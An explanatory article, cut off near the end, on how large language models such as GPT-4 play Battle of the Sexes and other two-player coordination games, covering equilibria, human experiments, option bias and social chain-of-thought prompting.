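# How large language models play Battle of the Sexes and other coordination games

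## What does Battle of the Sexes test, and what counts as playing it well?

Battle of the Sexes is a two-player game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced it in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions* with a story about a man and a woman planning an evening. He prefers a prize fight and she prefers a ballet, but both would rather go to the same event than to different ones, and they cannot talk beforehand. Some authors leave out the couple and call the game Bach or Stravinsky, after two concerts. More recently, researchers have given the game to large language models to see how they choose when a good result depends on a partner with different preferences.

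Battle of the Sexes is a coordination game, meaning that it has several stable outcomes, which the players reach only if their choices fit together. The difficulty varies between coordination games. In a pure coordination game, the players have no conflict. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road get past each other if both swerve left or both swerve right, and neither cares which, so each only has to guess what the other will do. The stag hunt, based on an example from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, adds risk. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a hare 7, while a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Both prefer the stag, but waiting for it is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 70% likely to turn up. Battle of the Sexes has no safe option, and the players disagree about which outcome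 is best, so they have to settle whose preference to follow as well as coordinate their choices.

### Three equilibria

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and other models the payoffs below. Player 1 prefers Football and player 2 prefers Ballet. The first number in each cell is player 1's points.

| | Player 2 picks Football | Player 2 picks Ballet |
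|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players choosing Football is an equilibrium because player 1 would fall from 10 points to 0 by switching alone, and player 2 would fall from 7 to 0. Player 2 would prefer that both choose Ballet, but can't bring that about alone. Both choosing Ballet is also an equilibrium, because either player would again fall to 0 by switching alone. The two outcomes in which the players choose differently are not equilibria, because both players score 0 and either could score more by switching.

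There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. A player is willing to randomise only if both options pay the same on average, so each player's probabilities have to leave the *other* player indifferent. Let q be the probability that player 2 picks Ballet. Football then earns player 1 an average of 10(1 − q), because it pays only when player 2 picks Football too, and Ballet earns 7q. Setting the two equal gives

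10(1 − q) = 7q, so q = 10/17, or about 59%.

The game is symmetric, so player 1 picks Football with the same probability. They meet at Football with probability 10/17 × 7/17 = 70/289, and at Ballet with the same probability, so they match about 48% of the time. Each expects 10 × 7/17 = 70/17 points, or about 4.1, which is less than the 7 points a player would get by always giving way to a partner who insists. They miss each other in the remaining rounds, either because both pick their own favourite (35% of all rounds) or because both pick the other's (17%).

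Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, give the general rule that the odds of a player insisting equal the higher matching payoff divided by the lower one, a ratio they call the degree of conflict. Here it is 10/7, or about 1.4. As the ratio grows, players insist more and match less. Two players who each flipped a coin would do slightly better than in the mixed equilibrium, averaging 4.25 points each, but they would not be in equilibrium because player 1 earns more by always picking Football against a partner who picks it half the time.

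Predicting which of the three equilibria players will reach is the problem of equilibrium selection, and it is hard in Battle of the Sexes. Each of the two pure equilibria favours one player, and the payoffs give no reason to choose one over the other. The mixed equilibrium gives both players the same expected payoff, but they fail to match in more than half the rounds. Lau and Mui note that several economists nonetheless regard it as the logical prediction for players who meet once and cannot communicate.

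### Playing ten rounds

In a one-shot game each player chooses once, whereas in a repeated game the same two players play several rounds and see what happened in earlier ones. They can then alternate, or take turns, by matching on one player's favourite in one round and on the other's in the next. The main patterns over ten rounds are as follows.

| Pattern of play | Player 1's total | Player 2's total | Rounds matched |
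|---|---|---|---|
| Football every time | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Alternation | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| Mixed equilibrium (average) | about 41 | about 41 | about 5 |
| Each insists on their own favourite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 can earn at most 100 points, and only if player 2 gives way in all ten rounds. If player 2 always chooses Ballet, player 1 can earn at most 70, by choosing Ballet too. Against a partner who alternates between the two, player 1 earns 85 by matching each choice and 50 by always choosing Football. So even a player who cares only about their own points has reason to pay attention to what the partner does and adapt.

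Alternation is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Suppose both players follow a fixed schedule of Football, Ballet, Football, Ballet. In a Ballet round, player 1 gets 7 by following the schedule and 0 by departing from it, and departing gains nothing in later rounds if player 2 keeps to the schedule regardless. The same holds in every round, because each round of the schedule is an equilibrium of the single game. The schedule therefore needs no threat of punishment, and it holds even in the final round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of trust and betrayal, by contrast, both players have an incentive to betray each other in a known last round. Akata and colleagues write that turn-taking is not "a straightforward equilibrium". That is fair for a single round, in which players can't take turns. For the repeated game, Lau and Mui count it among the equilibria, and so do Arifovic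 and Ledyard (2018) in *Learning to Alternate*.

Any schedule of matches passes the same test as alternation, and ten rounds allow 1,024 such schedules. Seven rounds of Football followed by three of Ballet, for example, give 91 points to player 1 and 79 to player 2. All 1,024 schedules produce the same joint total of 170, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one over another. Requiring equal totals still leaves 252. Luce and Raiffa relied on introspection, and suspected that "after some preliminary jockeying, the players would settle on a pattern of alternation".

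Lau and Mui give a reason for players to settle into taking turns. In their model, an endless game in which later points count for somewhat less, both players randomise until they happen to match, then take turns. If either breaks the pattern, both return to the mixed equilibrium. The prospect of turns gives each player less reason to insist on their preferred option at the start, since whoever gets less from the first match gets more in the next round. With payoffs of 10 and 7 and a discount of 10% per round, their formula gives a 53% chance that each player insists in any opening round, down from 59% in the one-shot game, so they match sooner. Longer turns would make going first more valuable, and both players would insist more often. Switching every round therefore gives the highest expected payoff among regular turn-taking patterns.

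### Coins and focal points

Players can also coordinate using a signal from outside the game. If both see the same coin toss, they can choose Football on heads and Ballet on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin as long as the other follows it, and each can expect 8.5 points a round on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It is fair in expectation, but ten tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time, whereas strict alternation over ten rounds always gives each player their preferred event five times.

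The coin has to be public, and each player has to expect the other to use it. Rounds can partly serve the same purpose, because they give players regular times to switch. Zhao (2021), in *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, ran laboratory games without rounds, where people could switch options at any moment, and found that players lacked a natural way to coordinate. Adding a regular signal that had no effect on the payoffs greatly helped them both to match and to alternate.

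Players can coordinate without any device if there is a focal point, an option that stands out so that each expects the other to pick it. Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. When he asked people to name heads or tails and match a partner, 31 of 44 said heads. In Battle of the Sexes, the option listed first in the instructions might serve as a focal point, though it would favour one player. An obvious choice can also keep players from a better outcome. *Compromise and Coordination* (He and Wu, 2018) added a third option with equal but lower payoffs. It helped people who met a new partner each round to coordinate, but it discouraged fixed partners from learning to alternate, which would have paid them more.

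### What people do

People often take turns, though far from always. In an experiment that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reported in 2001, 24 pairs played 50 rounds with the full payoff table in view. A match gave 18 points to one player and 6 to the other, and a mismatch gave each player 3. Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues report in *Learning Strategies* (2002) that most pairs averaged close to 12 points each, halfway between 18 and 6, and infer that these pairs alternated. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since 25 rounds of one match followed by 25 of the other would give the same average.

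Arifovic and Ledyard had about 20 pairs in each of four conditions play 40 rounds, and sorted the pairs by their last four moves. Players chose a number between 0 and 1 instead of one of two options, but nearly all pairs ended up at the extremes. With equal stakes (15 and 9 for a match) and both players' payoffs visible, 40% of pairs alternated, 30% settled on one player's favourite, and 30% did neither. Pairs took about five rounds to settle and about eight to start alternating. Hiding the partner's payoffs cut alternation to 29%. Hiding them and also making the stakes unequal cut it to 5%, with 65% of pairs settling on one player's favourite. The groups were small, so a single pair changes these figures by about five percentage points. The sorting rule also counted pairs who took turns in long blocks as having settled. Something like that happened in 16% of the experiments, so the figures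 probably understate turn-taking if long blocks are included.

They also noticed that alternation tends to begin when one player starts switching from the first round and the other catches on. In their computer simulations, 91% of pairs of learners came to alternate when only one started with a plan to do so, compared with 5% when neither did and 61% when both did. Two planners did worse than one because each opened with their own favourite, then both switched at once, so they kept failing to coordinate. Andalman and Kemp (2004) point out in *Alternation in the repeated Battle of the Sexes* that two identical players who never act at random cannot start alternating, because each mirrors the other. Starting requires some difference between the players or some luck, which matters for any experiment in which a program plays against a copy of itself.

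Andalman and Kemp also thought, from McKelvey and Palfrey's results and eight pairs of their own, that people rarely tolerate unfair rewards. Arifovic and Ledyard's settled pairs suggest that this is too strong, and the size of the payoff gap may partly explain why. *Compromise or Alternation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 96 students at Tsinghua University played 20 rounds with each of three successive partners and had an equal-payoff compromise available. Alternation was the most common strategy whether a match paid 250 and 50, 220 and 80, or 180 and 120. But when it paid 180 and 120, some pairs almost always chose the same player's favourite, which was rare in the other two conditions. The player who gave way still got 120, more than the 100 from the compromise. The gap between 10 and 7 is narrower still, so a player who always gives way in that version of the game has relatively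 little reason for resentment.

### Matching and sharing

These experiments usually score play by the coordination rate, the share of rounds in which both players pick the same option. The Tsinghua pairs in the 180-and-120 condition coordinated in 89% of rounds, about the same as in the other two conditions, even though some of them were not sharing. Comparing the two players' totals would reveal such a pair, but totals don't show the order in which the players were rewarded. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) simulated simple learning programs competing for a prize that pays in full only when a single program claims it. Standard fairness scores, which are based on accumulated rewards, often came out above 0.9 out of 1. But on measures that track who gets the prize and when, the same programs took turns less well than programs acting at random.

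One has to look at the sequence of moves to tell whether two players are taking turns, because the coordination rate is 100% whether they alternate for ten rounds or player 2 gives way in all ten.

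## How did GPT-4 and its contemporaries play?

Akata and colleagues turned Battle of the Sexes into a text prompt and had language models play it for ten rounds, against each other and against simple programs. They published a coordination rate for every pairing, along with GPT-4's moves against a partner that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds of that game.

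### From payoff table to prompt

The researchers wrote the payoff table as four plain sentences, one for each combination of choices. They labelled Football J and Ballet F so the model couldn't rely on associations with the words. The prompt told the model that it would play ten rounds with the same player, and which round it was in. Each player got its own version of the prompt, in which J gave player 1 more and F gave player 2 more.

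After every round, a program added both players' choices and points to each prompt and sent it back to the models. A model had no other memory of the game, so it could learn about its partner only from the prompt.

The model answered with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. Here the token was one letter, so the model could not write out any reasoning before choosing. Akata and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the answer is, to 0, which made the model give the more probable letter. At this setting the same prompt should produce the same answer each time, so the model could not play the mixed equilibrium. The prompt printed in the article includes the points each player would win but no instruction to win as many as possible.

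The May 2023 preprint by Akata and colleagues covers OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2025 article covers GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers also tried six smaller open models but dropped them because they picked the first option more than 95% of the time. This is an extreme case of option bias, a tendency to choose an option by its position or label regardless of its payoff.

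### Scores in six families of games

Before looking closely at any one game, the researchers surveyed 144 games in which two players each have two options. They sorted the games into six families and had the models play each other for ten rounds at a time, in both seats. Battle of the Sexes and games like it make up the biased family. In win–win games one outcome is best for both players. In second-best games both do better by jointly settling for their second choice. Unfair games let one player always come out ahead, and cyclic games have no stable outcome. Akata and colleagues report these average scores:

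| Family | Llama 2 | Claude 2 | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.731 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Unfair | 0.641 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Biased | 0.632 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.798 |
| Second-best | 0.486 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.692 | 0.763 |

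GPT-4 scored higher than the other models in every family of games, but its own scores were lowest in the biased and second-best families. The researchers concluded that the models do worse when the best choice isn't the one they would prefer, which is partly why they chose Battle of the Sexes for closer study.

The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion because of how they are calculated. Each score is a player's points divided by what that player would have earned if both players had always chosen that player's best outcome. In Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7, the divisor is 100 points over ten rounds. Two players who alternate perfectly score 0.85 each, and two who always meet at Football score 1.00 and 0.70, which also averages 0.85. No pair can average more than that. The maximum average differs a little between games in the family, but GPT-4's 0.798 should be compared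 with about 0.85, not with the 1 that two good players can each score in win–win games.

The same problem affects the second-best games. The article's example matrix for this family ranks each player's outcomes from 1 to 4, so two players who always settle for their second choice earn 3 out of 4 and score 0.75. GPT-4's lowest score in the survey, 0.763, is slightly above that.

With payoffs ranked from 1 to 4, two players choosing at random would average 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. Llama 2 and davinci-002 scored about the same as random play in biased games (0.632 and 0.629) and well below it in second-best games. So the table is more useful for comparing models within one family of games than for comparing families. Judging whether GPT-4 coordinates badly requires looking at individual games.

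### GPT-4 against fixed-strategy partners

The games are clearest against a fixed-strategy partner, a program that follows a set rule whatever the other player does. Akata and colleagues used three: one always chose Football, one always chose Ballet, and one alternated between them, starting with the other player's favourite. The coordination rates below come from the article's heat map, and the points follow from the payoffs.

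| GPT-4's seat | Partner's rule | Rounds matched | GPT-4's points | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 (prefers Football) | Always Football | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Player 1 | Always Ballet | 6 | 42 | 70 |
| Player 1 | Alternates | 5 | 50 | 85 |
| Player 2 (prefers Ballet) | Always Ballet | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Player 2 | Always Football | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Player 2 | Alternates | 5 | 50 if it kept to Ballet | 85 |

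Against the alternating partner, GPT-4 as first player chose Football in all ten rounds, so the two matched only in the five rounds when the partner also chose Football. If GPT-4 had matched its partner in the other five rounds, it would have earned 35 more points and its partner 50 more.

Insisting is a sensible way to begin such a game. A player who hasn't yet spotted the pattern averages 5 points a round by insisting, compared with 4.25 by choosing at random. Copying the partner's last move would fail to match the partner in every round after the first, because the partner switches every round. But the pattern is simple, and a player who insisted for four rounds and then followed it would finish with 71 points, compared with GPT-4's 50.

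Against a program that always chose Football, GPT-4 played well only as player 1, the player who prefers Football. As player 2, it chose Ballet in all ten rounds and earned nothing, although choosing Football would have earned it 7 points each round. The researchers nevertheless use this program as their example when they write that GPT-4 plays well against partners who stick to one option. Player 2 only had to match a fixed choice, not take turns, so GPT-4's difficulty seems to be broader than a failure to alternate.

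In self-play, where a model plays another copy of itself, the two copies of GPT-4 made the same choice in 60% of rounds. The first copy chose Football in four rounds and Ballet in six, as GPT-4 did against the always-Ballet program. The simplest explanation is that the second copy always chose Ballet and the first joined it in six rounds. The first would then have scored 42 points and the second 60, whereas taking turns would have given each 85.

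Even so, GPT-4 earned modestly more points on average than the other agents in Battle of the Sexes (a standardised difference of 0.28). Insisting on one option earns points whenever the partner chooses it too, and several of the other models almost always chose Football.

### High coordination rates from option bias

Llama 2 and davinci-002 coordinated in 100% of rounds, both in self-play and against each other. On coordination rate alone, these older models did much better than GPT-4.

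The rest of the heat map explains why. In the first seat, Llama 2 and davinci-002 chose Football in every round against every partner. In the second seat, where Ballet pays more, they matched the always-Football program every time and the always-Ballet program never, so they must have chosen Football there too. Against always-Ballet, this earned them 0 points over ten rounds, when choosing Ballet would have earned 100. They were not responding to the partner or to their own payoffs. In the printed prompts, Football is option J and comes first for both players, so a model that always picks the first option, or the letter J, would produce these results, and two such models would match on Football without coordinating in any useful sense.

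Two other models had a different problem as the second player. Text-davinci-003 matched the always-Ballet program in none of ten rounds and the always-Football program in one. Claude 2 matched the always-Ballet program in four rounds and the always-Football program in one. This looks more like difficulty understanding the game than stubbornness, since a stubborn model would have matched the program that always chose its favourite.

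Models also show this kind of option bias in other games when they have to answer without reasoning. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) gave four models single decisions in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. They varied the order of the options, their payoffs and the players' stated preferences, and ran each version 100 times. In the stag hunt, when GPT-3.5 could give only an answer, it chose option A in 67% of runs if A came first and option B in every run if B came first. When it could reason beforehand, those figures fell to 53% and 62%. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, depended less on position and tended more to choose the option with the largest possible payoff.

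In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4's favourite option changed depending on whether it was player 1 or player 2, but its choices may also reflect some bias towards an option's letter or position. The two roles are mirror images except for the letters and order of the options, yet when its partner insisted, GPT-4 gave way six times as player 1 and never as player 2. If these games used the printed prompts, GPT-4 switched more readily from the first option to the second than the reverse. Herr and colleagues found a lean towards the second option in GPT-4-Turbo and a stronger one in GPT-4o.

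Chance is another possible explanation. Text-davinci-003 also chose Football in all ten rounds as player 1 against GPT-4, so GPT-4 should have received the same prompts as it did against the always-Football program. Yet GPT-4 chose Football in six rounds against text-davinci-003 and in none against the program. Temperature 0 evidently did not make the games repeatable, and the rates are all multiples of ten, as they would be if each came from a single ten-round game, so the result of any single pairing is weak evidence.

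The program that takes turns is also a limited test partner. Two copies of it playing each other never matched, because they always switched at the same time. People who take turns can notice that they keep mismatching and adjust, but this program cannot.

### Changing the prompt

GPT-4's failure to alternate has much better support than the other results, because Akata and colleagues repeated that game with many different prompts. They changed the option labels from J and F to X and Q or R and H, expressed the payoffs in points, dollars or coins, and randomised the order of the options. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time under every combination of labels and units, so it matched its alternating partner in half the rounds. It also failed to alternate when they presented the game as a cooking competition or a collaborative project.

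The researchers then changed the payoffs in small steps, from a game in which GPT-4 preferred one option to a game in which it preferred the other. GPT-4 never alternated in any of these games. It repeated one option until the other had the higher payoff, then repeated that one. If matching on the favourite earns *a* points and matching on the other option earns *b*, a player who always chooses the favourite against an alternating partner averages *a*/2 a round. Following the partner's pattern would average (*a* + *b*)/2, so the player loses *b*/2 a round, or 3.5 points when the payoffs are 10 and 7. As the two payoffs approach each other, a player gives up less by accepting the other option, and always choosing the favourite loses close to half of the available points.

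These checks make it unlikely that a quirk of wording caused the result. But one-letter answers were a standard setting for all the models, so the checks can't distinguish a general failure to take turns from one that appears when GPT-4 must choose without reasoning in writing.

### Predicting the pattern without following it

GPT-4 failed to alternate with an alternating partner, even though it could predict that partner's moves. The researchers tested in two ways whether it had noticed the pattern. They first asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move while it was playing, and its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. They then showed it the record of its own game with the alternating partner, described as a game between two other players, and asked what player 2 would do next. This time its predictions were correct from round 3.

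So GPT-4 could extract the pattern from the text, and ignorance of its partner's behaviour doesn't explain its play in the later rounds. The difference between round 3 and round 5 is less informative, because an observer has seen only one switch by round 3. That is very little evidence for a rule, and an early start could be a lucky guess.

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4's play a behavioural flaw and describe it as selfish and uncoordinated. "Uncoordinated" is fair, but "selfish" fits their prisoner's dilemma games better, where GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection and gained points as a result. In Battle of the Sexes, as they acknowledge, GPT-4 lowered its own score by insisting on its preferred option.

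They also suggest that GPT-4 may lack long-term planning because it was trained to predict the next token. They base this on how it played in final rounds and in games of uncertain length. A lack of planning does little to explain the failure here, because a player facing a fixed alternating partner doesn't need to plan ahead. The best choice in each round is whatever the partner is about to choose, and GPT-4 could predict that.

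The answer format offers a more specific explanation. To predict its partner, GPT-4 only had to continue a sequence of alternating letters that the question pointed it to. To choose well, it had to predict the next letter without being asked and work out which of its own options would then give it the higher payoff, all within the computation that produced a single token. A model could predict correctly and still choose badly without having a settled tendency to insist on its preferred option. The prediction tests are as consistent with this explanation as with a behavioural flaw, and both could be partly right.

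The researchers acknowledge that they studied only two-option games, mostly of known length, and they suggest asking models to explain their strategies. Neither prediction test required GPT-4 to choose a move based on what it had just predicted, and the researchers tried that next.

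## Does predicting the partner first make a model coordinate?

Akata and colleagues next had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought (SCoT). With this method, GPT-4 took turns with the alternating program when GPT-4 was player 1. It also gave way to partners who insisted, which it had often failed to do before. Later experiments with other models were less encouraging, because some models predicted their partner's move correctly and still chose badly.

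### Two questions per round

In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. SCoT instead splits each round into two questions. The model first predicts which option the other player will choose. The second prompt repeats that prediction and asks the model to imagine the outcome of each of its own options, then pick the better one.

Suppose GPT-4 is player 1 and is playing round 6 against the alternating program, which has chosen Football, Ballet, Football, Ballet and Football. GPT-4 predicts Ballet. The second prompt includes that prediction and an instruction to compare the options. Football would earn 0 points and Ballet 7, so Ballet is the better choice. In the version of the prompt that Kang (2026) used for this game in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, the final answer is still a single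 letter. The main change is that the model's own prediction is in the prompt when it chooses.

With this prompt, GPT-4 began alternating in round 5, the round from which it had predicted the pattern correctly in the earlier test. It matched the program in eight rounds instead of five. Five of those matches were on Football and three on Ballet, so it scored 5 × 10 + 3 × 7 = 71 points, compared with 50 before and a possible 85. It lost the other 14 points in rounds 2 and 4, before it began alternating.

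The article's heat map also covers the other programs and GPT-4's play as player 2. The points below follow from its match rates.

| GPT-4's seat | Partner's rule | Rounds matched: plain prompt | Rounds matched: SCoT | Points: plain prompt | Points: SCoT | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Always Football | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Player 1 | Always Ballet | 6 | 9 | 42 | 63 | 70 |
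| Player 1 | Alternates | 5 | 8 | 50 | 71 | 85 |
| Player 2 | Always Ballet | 10 | 9 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Player 2 | Always Football | 0 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Player 2 | Alternates | 5 | 3 | 50 if it kept to Ballet | 30 at most | 85 |

The largest gain was against the program that always chose Football, where player 2's score rose from 0 points to 70. Player 2 only had to choose Football too, which doesn't require taking turns.

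As player 2 against the alternating program, GPT-4 did worse with SCoT than without it, matching in three rounds instead of five. It may have predicted for most of the game that the program would repeat its last move. The evidence that SCoT makes GPT-4 take turns therefore comes only from its play as player 1. Both the 80% as player 1 and the 30% as player 2 are uncertain, since each probably comes from a single game.

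### Matching by giving way

Two copies of GPT-4 that both used SCoT matched in all ten rounds, up from six without it. Both chose Football every time rather than taking turns, which gave 100 points to player 1 and 70 to player 2.

They got stuck because, once both had chosen Football, each had reason to expect Football again, and the best reply to Football is Football. A player who only replies to the move it expects never switches to Ballet while it expects its partner to choose Football. SCoT can therefore help a model follow a partner who takes turns, but it gives the model no reason to start taking turns itself.

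When only one copy used SCoT, that copy did most of the giving way:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds matched | Player 1's points | Player 2's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | Plain GPT-4 | 6 | 42 | 60 |
| SCoT | Plain GPT-4 | 9 | 63 | 90 |
| Plain GPT-4 | SCoT | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| SCoT | SCoT | 10 | 100 | 70 |

The copy with SCoT still earned more than a plain copy had in the same role, 63 points instead of 42 as player 1 and 70 instead of 60 as player 2. But its partner gained more, so a user who gave this prompt to their own model would help a stubborn opponent even more than their own model.

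### Playing with people

Akata and colleagues also tested the prompt on 195 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each person played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma, in random order. The researchers told participants that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. They randomly assigned each participant to either plain GPT-4 or GPT-4 with SCoT for both games. Participants earned a bonus for their points, and after each game they guessed whether they had played a human.

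In Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher when playing with the SCoT version (standardised regression estimate 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). They also matched their partner more often (0.33, interval 0.15 to 0.51). In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores barely differed (0.10, interval −0.31 to 0.51), though mutual cooperation rose slightly. Participants were also more likely to think the SCoT version was human (0.54).

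Random assignment makes this better evidence than the single games between programs, and it shows that the prompt helps with partners who don't follow a fixed rule. It is less clear how the prompt helps, because the higher scores were the people's, not GPT-4's, and a person's score rises whether the model takes turns or gives in. GPT-4 with SCoT mostly gave in to plain GPT-4, so it may have done the same with people who insisted.

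It is also unclear whether SCoT helps because the model thinks about its partner or because it does any extra reasoning at all. Akata and colleagues compared SCoT with a prompt that allowed only a one-letter answer. SCoT adds a prediction about the partner, but it also adds an instruction to compare the outcomes of the model's own options, and it splits the decision into two answers.

### Good predictions, poor replies

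In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) directly tested the link between prediction and choice. They split theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and will do, into two kinds. Literal theory of mind is predicting what a partner will do, and functional theory of mind is acting well given what the partner does. People who can predict a partner usually use the prediction when they choose, but Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume language models do the same.

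They scored literal theory of mind by the share of correct predictions. For functional theory of mind they used regret, the gap between the points a player could have earned against that partner and the points it did earn. Over *T* rounds, the regret per round is

(1/*T*) × Σ (best possible points in round *t* − points earned in round *t*).

The researchers kept the payoffs of 10 and 7 but extended the game to 100 rounds. In the main tests, the partner always chose the same option, which the researchers picked at random. If the two options are equally common, a player who always chooses Football loses nothing against half of the partners and 7 points a round against the other half, for an average regret of 3.5, compared with 4.25 for a player who tosses a coin each round.

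With one version of SCoT, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, predicted 97% of its partner's moves correctly but was much worse at choosing its own. If it had always made the best reply to its predictions, it would have lost only 0.18 points a round. It actually lost 2.08, almost the same as the 2.06 it lost when it chose directly without SCoT.

The researchers then tried more prompts on Meta's Llama 3 70B, with these results in Battle of the Sexes:

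| Method | Regret per round |
|---|---|
| Plain question and answer | 1.39 |
| Chain of thought | 2.48 |
| Chain of thought with three worked examples | 0.53 |
| SCoT, with the prediction given as an answer to a question | 1.61 |
| SCoT, with the prediction taken from the likeliest next word | 3.44 |
| Told the partner's actual move | 1.34 |
| Told the actual move and urged to maximise points | 0.79 |
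| Simple learning algorithm | 0.21 |

Neither version of SCoT did better than the plain question. The first did about the same, given the margins of error, and the second did about as badly as always choosing Football. The learning algorithm did far better than either, although it had to learn the payoffs by trying both options.

Llama 3's regret was 1.34 even when it was given its partner's actual move and only had to choose the same letter to play well. A better prediction could not have helped, so the model's difficulty was in using information about its partner to choose its own move.

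Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models struggle to reason over a long history. That may be part of the explanation, since GPT-4's games lasted only ten rounds. But a model doesn't need the history once it has the partner's next move, and Llama 3 played worse when the history was removed from the prompt. Removing the payoff table instead made little difference (0.88 compared with 0.79), which suggests that the model barely used the payoffs. The researchers draw a similar conclusion.

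More reasoning did not reliably help either. Llama 3 did worse when it reasoned freely than when it just answered, but much better after seeing three examples of good reasoning. The best results came from a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained on the larger model's outputs. Without stating a prediction first, it lost only 0.13 points a round against partners who always chose the same option. It would have lost slightly more, 0.23 points a round, if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions.

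The same model lost 0.05 points a round against a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the other player's last move. This test is easier than it sounds, because a player who keeps choosing Football soon has a partner who chooses Football too, and so earns nearly the maximum. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply to tit-for-tat takes more thought, the model lost 4.79 points a round.

These results show that SCoT is not a general remedy, because it works only if the model can make good use of its own prediction. They don't refute the GPT-4 results, since Riemer and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 or use partners that took turns on a schedule. GPT-4 apparently could use its predictions, at least as player 1, because it chose well against the alternating program as soon as it could predict the program's moves.

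### What thinking one round ahead can achieve

Kang analyzes mathematically what would happen if models carried out SCoT perfectly. Each player calculates the probability of each of the partner's possible next moves, assumes the partner will make the most likely one, and picks the best reply to it. A fixed rule breaks ties, so no player chooses at random.

Kang proves that if all players follow this rule in an endlessly repeated game, and all learn to predict how play will continue, then from some round onwards every round is a Nash equilibrium of the single game. The argument has three steps:

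1. Since no player randomises, each has one definite next move after any history.
2. Players who learn to predict the course of play become ever more certain of that move, so eventually the move they consider likeliest is the one that happens.
3. From then on, everyone is choosing the best reply to what the others actually do, so every round is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument depends on the assumption that players learn to predict each other. Kang shows that this holds if each player starts with beliefs that don't rule out what will actually happen, and updates them correctly. The argument fails if a partner chooses at random, because no single prediction is then correct. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of rounds needed, so it guarantees nothing about the first ten.

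The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In Battle of the Sexes, always meeting at Football and alternating both satisfy it, because each round of alternation is an equilibrium. GPT-4's play is consistent with this. Against a program that was already alternating, it could follow one round at a time, choosing Ballet whenever it expected Ballet and getting 7 points instead of 0. With another SCoT player, it had no alternating partner to follow, and the two stayed at Football.

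Turn-taking can be harder in other games that require planning ahead. In one of Kang's games, two shops take turns running a promotion, and each would gain in the current round by promoting out of turn. The threat of a two-period price war deters them, but a player who looks only at the current round ignores that threat and breaks the pattern.

Kang tested these ideas with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, playing against a copy of itself. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and he ran every condition 20 times. He compared three methods:

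- **Base:** the model chose directly, with its built-in reasoning switched off.
- **SCoT:** the model predicted its partner's move and then chose.
- **Planning:** the model identified its partner's strategy from a list. A program then simulated how each possible strategy of its own would do against that one over future rounds, and played the best.

In Battle of the Sexes, all three methods reached an equilibrium in every late round that Kang scored (190 to 200). SCoT could not improve this result because the model already matched its copy without it.

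In a harder task, Kang described a particular cooperative pattern in the prompt and told each model to expect its partner to follow it. He then measured how often the pair's moves fitted that pattern. The planning method scored 100% in Battle of the Sexes, while Base and SCoT scored 0%. When the players had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards, planning scored 78.6% and the others again scored 0%.

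Kang takes this as evidence that cooperation over many rounds requires planning. The zeros for Battle of the Sexes are hard to interpret, however, because a pair could meet in every round and still score zero. He describes two cooperative patterns for this game, staying with one option and taking turns. If the target was turn-taking, a pair that always met at Football would have matched it in about half of the rounds. A score of zero would mean either that the players failed to coordinate and kept missing each other, or that they took turns perfectly but one round out of step with the target. If the target was a single option, a pair that always met at the other one would have scored zero.

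In the planning experiment, Qwen only had to recognise its partner's strategy, and the program did the planning. The experiment shows that a language model combined with a planner can keep to a long-term pattern, but not that the model can do so by itself.

### When both players predict

A prediction can also fail because the partner is making one too. If each player in Battle of the Sexes expects the other to insist on their own favorite, both give way and they choose different options.

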